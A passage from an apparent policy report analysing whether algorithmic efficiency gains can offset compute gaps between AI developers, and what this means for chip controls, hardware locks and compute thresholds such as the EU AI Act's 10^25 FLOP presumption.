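The meek developer falls further behind in compute and in time but almost catches up in loss. After 20 years the leader would spend about $110 trillion on a single training run, roughly what the world economy produces in a year, so the last row is not a realistic forecast. But the conclusion doesn't depend on such spending. Gundlach and colleagues also let the leader's spending growth slow or stop after five years, and the loss gap hardly changes.

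The date of the peak is less certain. With an older scaling law, whose exponent is only 0.057, the peak comes after nine or ten years instead of three.

Loss is abstract, so the exercise is repeated with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects. The two developers first score about the same, then the leader pulls well ahead, and later the scores converge. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer.

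Their data on real models is mixed. By 2025, the best models sold at a fixed low price had come close to the best models at any price. But when they used parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

The argument assumes that both developers train their models to predict text from the same source. Predicting human text takes a limited set of skills, and once a model has the common ones, more compute mostly adds rare ones. Reinforcement learning and training on its own output can teach a model skills that human text does not contain, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their conclusion holds there. This is a serious gap because developers such as DeepSeek now put a substantial share of their compute into such training.

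### Small differences on long tasks

Even if the loss gap shrinks to almost nothing, the remaining difference may matter a great deal. Tucker and colleagues point out that a system that succeeds 99% of the time completes 99 tasks on average before its first error, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time completes 999. For someone who needs a long unbroken run of successes, this gain of less than one percentage point makes the system about ten times as useful.

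Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply this to tasks with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, the longest task it can finish with probability s has

H = ln s ÷ ln p

steps. Suppose the follower makes an error on 1% of steps and the leader on 0.8%, about the same proportion as the losses of the two developers with 1 and 10 units of compute. A shared improvement then cuts both error rates to a tenth.

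| | Follower's error rate | Leader's error rate | Follower finishes half of its tasks at | Leader finishes half of its tasks at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1% | 0.8% | 69 steps | 86 steps |
| After | 0.1% | 0.08% | 693 steps | 866 steps |

The gap in error rates between the two models has fallen from 0.2 percentage points to 0.02, while the gap in task length has grown from 17 steps to 173. The leader's tasks are 25% longer in each row.

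To see whether real models behave like this, Sinha and colleagues gave them a task that takes almost no skill. Each model received a list of words, each paired with a number. The researchers then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but the larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns. Error rates rose as the task went on, so the formula is too simple. They rose partly because the models' earlier mistakes led them to make new ones, a problem that reasoning models largely avoided. Even so, a test of single steps would have missed most of the difference between small and large models.

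*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the meek-models result depends on the measure. The paper narrows an earlier claim by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, who also co-wrote this one. The leader and follower eventually converge on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score. On a measure without a limit, they converge only if it grows more slowly than log(log C). When compute grows exponentially, log C grows in proportion to time, so the leader's log C settles at a fixed multiple of the follower's. Taking the logarithm again turns that multiple into a fixed difference, and the gap on any faster-growing measure is at least as durable.

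METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In METR's 2025 estimate, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat the horizon as a function of effective training compute and note that the two have grown at almost the same rate. This is only a correlation over a few years, but if it holds, a follower with a constant tenfold compute disadvantage, 11 months behind, would always manage tasks about a third as long as the leader's: 1 hour against 3 at first, and later 100 hours against 300.

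Fogelson and colleagues model a follower whose spending stays flat while the leader's triples every year. Their constants give the following figures, which they describe as stylised estimates rather than forecasts:

| Years after the start | Success on one-hour tasks, leader | Success on one-hour tasks, follower | Time horizon, leader | Time horizon, follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89% | 56% | 11 hours | 1.3 hours |
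| 10 | 99.97% | 97% | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |

After ten years, the difference would hardly matter to a company that wants help with one-hour tasks, but it would matter a great deal to one that wants to hand over whole projects. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that compute controls only delay a rival when a capability has a ceiling, but can keep the rival behind permanently when the capability has none.

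### Zero-sum competition

In a direct contest, being slightly better can be worth a great deal. Pilz and colleagues mention financial trading, where a slightly faster firm can take a profit before the others, and lawsuits, where one side's win is the other's loss. If the best model takes the whole market, as Tucker and colleagues note, an equal gain for everyone doesn't change who wins, because the ranking stays the same.

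Most contests involve some luck, and the mathematics of game ratings can take account of it. In the Bradley-Terry model, which underlies chess ratings, each player has a strength, and

chance of winning = own strength ÷ (own strength + opponent's strength)

Studies of board games such as Hex and Connect Four have found that a program's strength rises as a power of its training compute, at least until it approaches perfect play. If strength rises with the square root of effective compute, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute wins 24% of the time against the leader. If better algorithms then triple effective compute for both, their strengths rise by the same factor and the follower still wins 24% of the time. Both programs would win more often against a human opponent whose strength stays fixed.

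If the follower instead triples its own compute with smuggled or unlocked chips, it wins 35% of the time. This adds 11 percentage points to its chance of winning, both before and after the shared gain in efficiency. A developer in this kind of contest will therefore pay as much for the chips after the shared gain as before it, so better algorithms that everyone has are neither a substitute for ungoverned compute nor a complement to it.

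## Efficiency gains that favour one side

A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute has to be ten times as efficient to end up with the same effective compute. If A is algorithmic efficiency, C is physical compute and E is effective compute,

follower's E ÷ leader's E = (follower's A ÷ leader's A) × (follower's C ÷ leader's C)

Efficiency gains that help both sides equally don't change the gap between them. The follower narrows the gap only through methods that the leader lacks or that help the leader less. The gap widens if the leader keeps better methods secret, or if a shared method works better with more chips.

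### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests the usual assumption that a better method improves efficiency by the same factor at every scale. The researchers, most of them at MIT, started from the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023, and tried to identify the inventions that produced it.

Researchers ran ablations, experiments that swap one part of a model for an older version to measure how much compute the newer part saves. Most of the newer parts cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), they made a small model 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate results. Including published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better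 ways of splitting text into tokens raises the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 of the overall efficiency gain unexplained.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the lowest loss each design reached with compute C:

- LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067
- Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^−0.093

The Transformer's advantage grows with compute because its exponent is larger. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to bring the reducible loss (the part above 1.9) down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. Extending the curves to the compute typical of notable models in 2017 gives a factor of 77.

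Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute. If both use LSTMs, the leader's reducible loss is 10^−0.067, or 86%, of the follower's. If both switch to Transformers, the gap widens, and the leader's reducible loss is 10^−0.093, or 81%, of the follower's. With LSTMs, the leader would need 24 times the follower's compute for the same advantage.

Ungoverned chips also become more valuable. Tripling the number of chips triples a developer's effective compute if it uses LSTMs. If it uses Transformers, its effective compute, still measured against LSTMs, grows by a factor of 3^(0.093/0.067), or about 4.6.

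Another scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute better between the size of the model and the amount of data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised putting most of any increase into size. Two years later, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study found that size and data should grow equally. The earlier advice did little harm to small models but wasted a lot of compute on large ones. The reconstruction for 2023 is as follows:

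| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× |
| All other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add. For a very small training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the changes together may improve efficiency by only a factor of 20, less than chips improve in a decade.

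Part of the measured efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year may come from growth in compute rather than from new inventions. This weakens the idea that a developer short of chips can catch up by waiting for efficiency to improve at that rate. In one illustration, the researchers train a single design, a Transformer with mixture of experts, with more compute each year. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. A developer whose compute stayed the same would not have gained that 63%.

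The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the researchers extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI described an earlier version of the study as "heroically extrapolating". Changing the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% either way gives totals from 485 to 35,860, though the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total. Few people have tried to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the difference. The study also stops at 2023, before reasoning models, and includes no experiments on data.

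DeepSeek and OpenAI both adopted Transformers long ago. A new method will widen the gap between them only if it also works better at scale. Mixture of experts, the source of DeepSeek's largest saving, may be such a method. The MIT researchers counted it as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain rises with compute. The gain is 7 times at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20 times at only 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning for reasoning also works better at scale, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reward success, but it found no conclusive evidence.

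Some methods favour the smaller developer. Forethought cites a study in which filtering out poor training data helped models trained with little compute, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

### Advances that work on small models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide algorithmic advances into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. They estimated the gain from each advance using published results, then tested several methods on two small models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means that a model needed more compute with the method than without it.

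| Method | Type | Estimate from published results | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50× | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11× | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation (keeps values inside the model in a stable range) | Independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
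| Rotary embeddings (record word order) | Independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The two independent methods plus FlashAttention (faster attention) | Independent | no estimate | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sparse attention made the smaller model much less efficient and the larger one only slightly less. A compute-dependent method should do better as models grow, and this one did, but it did not help at either size tested. The combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by almost half from the smaller model to the larger. If it kept falling as models grew, these methods would favour small developers rather than help everyone equally. Two model sizes are too few to show whether it would, and each run lasted only 50,000 steps, whereas full training takes about 600,000.

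Both studies find that the largest gains came from methods that work best at scale. Henry Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, thinks such methods account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), he adds that these methods include the most important ones in DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek had enough compute to benefit from efficiency gains that depend on scale. Sanderson and colleagues expect mixture of experts to help most above about 10²³ FLOP, and V3's pre-training took 33 times that. Scale-dependence is therefore a more serious problem for a start-up or a university than for DeepSeek, although a leader with ten times DeepSeek's compute would still gain more than DeepSeek.

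### How much compute research needs

A follower might make up for its missing chips by learning from the leader which ideas work, because finding out takes far more compute than training the final model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies, using stock-market filings for the two Chinese ones:

| Company | Research and development compute, over about a year | Share spent on final training runs |
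|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI spent about a tenth of its budget on final training runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that it never released. A company that already knew exactly what works could have skipped all of this and repeated the final runs, so perfect knowledge would be enough to offset a tenfold gap in spending.

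In practice, followers still need experiments. If they could skip most of them, final training runs would make up a much larger share of their spending than of OpenAI's. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's is about twice as high, but falls to about 12% when its video models are excluded. Denain and Wu had to guess how efficiently the companies used their chips, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

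But some innovations took very little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the paper that introduced each one. About half would have been possible on no more than eight H100s. A cap on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would also have allowed about half. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

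The Transformer is the best example of a discovery that a small developer could have made even though large developers would profit most from it. Its inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all the models in their paper and trained them on a machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100. The gain grew with scale, but in the MIT experiments Transformers were already well ahead of LSTMs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP.

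Half of the inventions may not account for half of the progress, because the catalogue gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. Barnett also counts only published successes, leaving out failed experiments and much of the later work needed to show that a method still helps in large models. A developer without a large cluster might discard a method that helps only at scale, because it could look like a failure when tested on eight chips.

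Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI might improve itself, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though fewer experiments are close in size to the largest models. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company can now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. An independent researcher has far fewer, but DeepSeek, which trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, could easily run an experiment of that size.

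The compute needed to develop algorithmic innovations is also rising. Barnett found that, among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the number of operations grew 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, almost a third of the FLOP used to pre-train DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek could still develop such a method, but it could test far fewer ideas at once than OpenAI could.

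Discovery may also need less compute than the history of innovation suggests, because most past innovations came from researchers with plenty of chips. Barnett thinks researchers under strict compute limits would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, and look for methods that suit smaller models. A shortage could then lead to inventions that help the follower more than the leader.

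A limit on the cluster size of governed chips would not affect much of this early research. A developer could try ideas on eight locked chips and stay within the limit. It would have a reason to unlock a larger cluster when it wanted to test a promising idea at scale or use it in a large model.

### Replacing experiments with researchers

A developer with few chips could hire more people to design better experiments and choose among ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well this works using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They model research effort, F, as

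F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour replaces compute. Suppose the two have equal weight, and a follower has a tenth of the leader's research compute. To match the leader's research effort, it needs

- 2.5 times as many researchers if σ is 2.58,
- ten times as many if σ is 1, and
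- more than any number of researchers could provide if σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu got the first of these values, 2.58, when they measured research compute directly. When compute became cheaper relative to salaries, companies responded by using much more of it per employee. If that value is right, lower pay could help Chinese companies a lot. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek and about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek could hire 2.5 times as many junior researchers for about the same money, if it could find enough good candidates.

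Their other model assumes that progress depends on the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models. It gives an elasticity of about zero, so extra researchers would not help without extra experiments.

Neither result is strong. The data consist of 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, which makes the number of large experiments constant. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

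AI systems that do research may give leaders another advantage, because leaders have the best models and the most chips to run them on. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips only if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. Even below 15%, better models speed up their owner's research, so the capability gap could widen while the compute gap stayed the same.

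### Who learns from whom

Rivals can copy an important idea quickly. Academics came fairly close to matching Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, with little public information about its design. After OpenAI released o1, several companies produced reasoning models within months. Epoch AI gives both examples but doubts that copying closes a tenfold gap. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile.

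Leaders also learn from followers, particularly those that publish as openly as DeepSeek. Researchers move in both directions between leading and smaller companies, and some have left OpenAI for the French company Mistral. Epoch AI thinks the leaders probably attract the best people because they pay more, and notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

The longer a leader keeps its methods secret, the larger its advantage. If methods improve 2.8-fold a year and the leader keeps its methods secret for six months, it is 1.7 times as efficient as a follower that otherwise keeps up. A tenfold lead in compute then becomes a 17-fold lead in effective compute. Fogelson and colleagues note that secrecy can greatly slow a follower's progress, but that their long-run results still hold as long as some progress is shared.

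Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure the efficiency gains that companies keep to themselves. They compared the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, with each model's training compute, release date and developer. Progress shared by the whole field raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold between the first part of their study period, which began in late 2022, and the last, which ended in early 2025. Some companies also got far more out of their compute than others. Microsoft was about 61 times as efficient as small developers, while DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient.

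A 61-fold difference in efficiency would more than cancel a tenfold gap in compute, but differences that large appeared mainly among smaller models. For the best-performing models, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. The company figures also include the effects of better data and learning from stronger models, so they don't measure algorithms alone. The Phi models, which learned largely from synthetic data, probably account for much of Microsoft's figure.

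Mertens and colleagues also found large differences within companies. Among the major developers, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th, after controlling for release date and developer. A single efficient model is therefore weak evidence that its developer has a lasting advantage.

### Distillation

Training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, mainly helps followers, since the leader has no stronger rival to learn from. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's output, which cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of several on a science test and by a factor of hundreds or more on a mathematics test. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation has the same effect as using several times more compute.

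Distillation isn't strictly an algorithmic gain, because the follower relies on compute that the leader has already paid for. The leader can end the advantage by keeping its best model private or selling access only to chosen customers. Distillation also works less well in very small models. R1 scored 71.5% on the science test, but the smallest Qwen model trained on its output scored 33.8%.

### Can efficiency overcome a tenfold gap?

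In April 2026, Epoch AI concluded that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't fully close the gap at the frontier. It expects new inventions to favour the leaders, if they favour anyone, and copying to help both sides. Distillation probably narrows the gap severalfold, but not tenfold. Epoch AI says its evidence is limited and does not rule out an exception.

DeepSeek-R1 may already be an example of a one-sided efficiency gain. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gives a speculative figure of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, which R1 roughly matched in performance. Part of that tenfold difference comes from timing. R1 was built on V3, which appeared seven months after GPT-4o, the model that probably formed the basis of o1. Seven months of algorithmic progress at 2.8 times a year accounts for a factor of 1.8, leaving more than a factor of 5 unexplained. DeepSeek's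 own engineering and distillation may account for some of it, and the estimate for o1 may be too high. DeepSeek also knew from o1 that training a model to reason would work, whereas OpenAI had to run the experiments that showed this.

Another objection to Epoch AI's conclusion is that separate savings multiply. If distillation cut the compute a developer needed by a factor of 4, skipping some experiments cut it by another 2, and the developer's own methods cut it by 1.25, the total saving would be a factor of 10. These figures are invented but not extreme. However, the savings overlap, because learning from a leader's outputs is one way of avoiding experiments. The developer would also still depend on the leader's model, so it could catch up this way but not move ahead.

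To overtake the leader, a follower would need a large discovery of its own, and one could be enough. According to Epoch AI, the techniques behind reasoning models let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. A follower that found the next method of that size could match the leader until rivals copied the method. But OpenAI, one of the companies with the most compute, made the last such discovery, and a company that publishes its methods as openly as DeepSeek does would soon lose the advantage.

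The case for efficiency is stronger when a developer wants one particular ability rather than the best general model. Distillation saved far more compute on mathematics than on science, and some small models in the study by Mertens and colleagues reached modest scores with a fiftieth of the compute that earlier ones needed. Such a developer may not have to close a tenfold gap.

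## Reaching a fixed level of capability

Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs only an AI model that is good enough to find a way in, not the best one available. The same is true of a group that wants help building a weapon. Such actors need to reach a capability threshold, a fixed level of ability that is dangerous or useful whatever rivals can do. For them, as for the developer with a fixed target in the earlier example, better algorithms can replace ungoverned compute entirely.

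If OpenAI and a small follower share an efficiency gain equally, the ratio between them stays the same, but the follower still gets closer to any fixed level of capability. If better algorithms put a capable hacking model within the follower's budget, improvements in OpenAI's models don't make a hospital any safer unless somebody uses those models to repair the hospital's software. Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, applies this distinction to export controls. If the United States only wants to stay ahead, algorithmic progress in China may not matter much. If it also wants to keep China from gaining certain abilities, that progress could let China get around the controls.

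### Waiting for better algorithms

Imagine that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training today and that an actor can use only 10²⁵. The actor can unlock ten times as much compute and start training at once, or wait until better algorithms have cut the requirement to a tenth. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is

t = ln 10 ÷ ln g

This is the formula for the time lag behind a leader, except that the threshold replaces the leader. If efficiency triples every year, the actor waits about 2.1 years.

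| Efficiency gain per year | Wait from today | Wait left after one year | Wait left after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 2.2 years | 1.2 years | 3 months |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 years | 5 weeks |
| 8 times | 1.1 years | 6 weeks | none |

The rate of 2.8 is the historical estimate, and 8 is in the range of newer, much less certain estimates. The real wait could be longer than any of these, because the actor has to learn about the new methods and, at 10²⁵ FLOP, would not get the full benefit of those that depend on scale.

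Evasion therefore lets this actor reach the capability sooner, but the time saved shrinks as the threshold gets closer. Suppose that having the capability is worth $50 million a year and that efficiency triples annually. The actor would pay up to $105 million to unlock its chips today, $55 million in a year and $5 million in two years. A lock that costs $60 million to break would not deter the actor today, but the same lock would deter it a year later. If efficiency instead grew eightfold each year, the lock would deter the actor from the start.

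Breaking the lock also takes time. If the actor needs 18 months to find a flaw and apply it to enough chips, breaking the lock brings the capability forward by only seven months. A designer who can't make a lock too expensive to break may still be able to delay the actor long enough that breaking it isn't worthwhile.

If the gap is larger and the capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP, the actor has to wait 4.2 years for better algorithms, or 2.1 years with ten times more compute. But it gains nothing by unlocking the chips today, because it would still have to wait those 2.1 years. The value of evasion starts to fall only once the remaining gap is smaller than tenfold.

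The actor can also shorten the wait by running its legal chips for longer. Suppose those chips take three months to perform 10²⁵ operations. If efficiency triples every year, the fastest plan is to wait 11 months and then train for another 11. By then the algorithms are 2.7 times as efficient, and the longer run supplies 3.6 times the compute, which multiply to give the factor of ten. The model is ready after 22 months, compared with 28 for an actor that trains for only three months.

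None of this helps an actor with a deadline. A government that expects a war next year gets no value from a capability that arrives in two years, so it would pay up to the capability's full value to have it now.

### How efficiency erodes a compute cap

Governments can also limit the size of training runs directly. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP keeps developers below a given level of capability only until algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, the cap has to fall to about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP (10²⁵ ÷ 27) after three years to keep them below the same level. That is roughly the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. If efficiency grew 2.8 times a year, the cap would have to fall to 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP over the same period, and at 8 times a year, to 2 × 10²² FLOP.

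Supporters of compute limits accept that algorithmic progress can weaken them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which makes the general case for governing AI through compute, predicts that progress in hardware and software will erode many of the mechanisms it discusses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) advocates worldwide compute thresholds at which development would have to pause, because tests for dangerous abilities can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. It recommends giving regulators the power to revise the thresholds quickly as algorithms improve.

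Existing laws mostly use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). In the United States, a 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

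DeepSeek-V3 shows how efficiency can keep a developer under such a threshold. Training it took a third of the EU's compute threshold, while training Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 was the better model in DeepSeek's own tests, but the presumption covers only Llama.

Pre-training V4-Pro, DeepSeek's best model, took roughly 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is very close to the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Under the Act's introductory text, compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data also counts. Including it may well push the total above the threshold, but the estimate is too rough to tell.

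### The dispute over compute thresholds

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but only as a first filter for regulators. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, and a cloud company can check the figure without learning how the model works. The duties fall on companies that can afford large training runs and so can probably afford to comply. Tests of what a flagged model can do should then determine which safeguards it needs.

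The AI Act mostly works this way. A developer whose model is above the threshold may show that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact warrant it.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for any fixed threshold to work. As evidence, she cites a public leaderboard on which the average score of each day's best model with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She adds that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over another number.

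Hooker also points out that the rules don't specify how to count operations. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, a regulator could count only the experts that handle each token or all of them. For DeepSeek-V3, counting only the active experts gives a third of the EU threshold, and counting all of them gives six times the threshold. The first figure is closer to the number of operations the chips performed, but a developer near the threshold would benefit from any ambiguity.

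Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker neglects the purpose of the thresholds, which is to prompt a closer look. This is a good answer for harmless models above the threshold, because the closer look will clear them, but a weaker one for dangerous models below it, which may never get one. More efficient algorithms produce more of these dangerous models below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model, but only after someone notices it.

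### Which way a threshold should move

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, the European Commission must amend the thresholds when necessary, in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". It can do this through a delegated act, without a new law. However, Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the Act contains no formula for adjusting the compute threshold automatically.

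Most political pressure so far has been to raise the threshold, though better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to spare their own companies. Ansari reports that some researchers also recommend raising it to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically. More models exceed a fixed threshold every year as developers buy more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. Regulators may not have the staff to examine that many.

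People who want to raise the threshold and people who want to lower it often have different aims. A regulator who wants to watch the most capable models has to raise the threshold as training runs grow. The largest runs have grown about fourfold a year, so a threshold of 10²⁵ would have to rise to 6.4 × 10²⁶ after three years. A regulator who wants to catch every model above a fixed level of ability would have to lower it to 3.7 × 10²³ over the same period. These thresholds differ by a factor of about 1,700, so a single threshold cannot serve both aims for long.

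Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically each year to catch a set percentage of new models. Heim and Koessler mention a similar threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. Both would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but they would gradually stop covering models with abilities that had once justified scrutiny. Hooker would partly make up for this by using an index of several risk measures instead of compute alone.

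A threshold stated in effective compute, which includes algorithmic progress, would directly solve the problem of erosion. Heim and Koessler advised regulators against such a threshold for now. Researchers don't agree on how to measure effective compute, nobody knows a model's figure until after training, and checking the figure could expose a company's secret methods.

### Dangerous tools that take little training

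Some dangerous abilities may never have required much compute. Training AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, according to Pilz and colleagues. They worry that similar tools, such as models that predict how a virus interacts with its host, could help someone develop a biological weapon. One H800 running at the speed DeepSeek achieved would perform that many operations in three and a half days. Chip controls cannot delay an actor who wants such a tool, because building it requires neither better algorithms nor unlocked chips.

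A lower threshold for biological models doesn't easily solve this. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools take about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so any threshold low enough to include them would cover very many developers. The American order set the threshold for biological models at 10²³ operations. Hooker writes that one protein model had already used six times that much compute and was not clearly more dangerous than earlier ones, and that a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

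Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models. But an actor can sometimes make up for a small training run by using more compute to run the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens regulation based on training compute, because a model below a threshold could become as powerful as those above it. Counting the compute used to run the model as well would not easily solve this problem, because the total would depend on how each user uses the model.

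Hooker cites estimates that improvements made after the main training run, such as having the model reason step by step or choose the best of several answers, help as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. In the example with a tenfold gap, a fivefold gain would cut the wait from 2.1 years to about 8 months, and a 20-fold gain would eliminate it. In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought such improvements were unlikely to let a model match others trained with many times more compute. Reasoning techniques have since produced a roughly tenfold saving in pre-training compute, which makes that view harder to hold.

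The gains from using more compute per answer do level off. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out that a model at the level of GPT-4 might waste most of the compute if given 100,000 times more for each answer, and that overcoming such limits takes a lot of research. But an attacker with one valuable target can use far more compute on each answer than a company with millions of users can. The proposed chips that can run models freely but can't be joined into large training clusters would not prevent this.

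The actor may not need to train a model. If a leading developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with enough chips to run it gets its abilities immediately, and the developer can't take them back. Thieves who copy the parameters get the same result. In either case, the actor gains nothing by unlocking chips for training, though it may still want chips to run the model.

### When defenders also improve

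The level of capability needed to cause harm can change. A model that could break into most hospital networks today may fail next year if the hospitals have repaired their software. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the rate of algorithmic progress as the upper limit on how fast a compute threshold needs to fall. If society gets better at withstanding attacks, the threshold can fall more slowly, stay the same or rise.

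A small change to the waiting formula takes account of this. Suppose that better defences multiply the effective compute an attacker needs by h each year. With the same tenfold gap, the wait becomes

t = ln 10 ÷ (ln g − ln h)

If efficiency triples every year, so that g is 3, the results are:

| Defences multiply the requirement each year by | Wait without evasion |
|---|---|
| 1 (no improvement) | 2.1 years |
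| 1.5 | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 5.7 years |
| 3 | no end |

In the last row, the defenders gain as much from progress as the attacker does. The attacker's goal then depends on its capability relative to theirs, so shared efficiency gains never enable it to reach that goal.

Improving defences can make evading compute governance more attractive, because an attacker gains less by waiting for more efficient algorithms. Ten times more compute saves the attacker 2.1 years if defences stand still, and 5.7 years if they double the effective compute an attack requires every year. Governed chips may therefore have to be harder to break when defenders are doing well. This doesn't apply if the defences also limit the damage from a successful attack, since the ability to attack is then worth less to the attacker.

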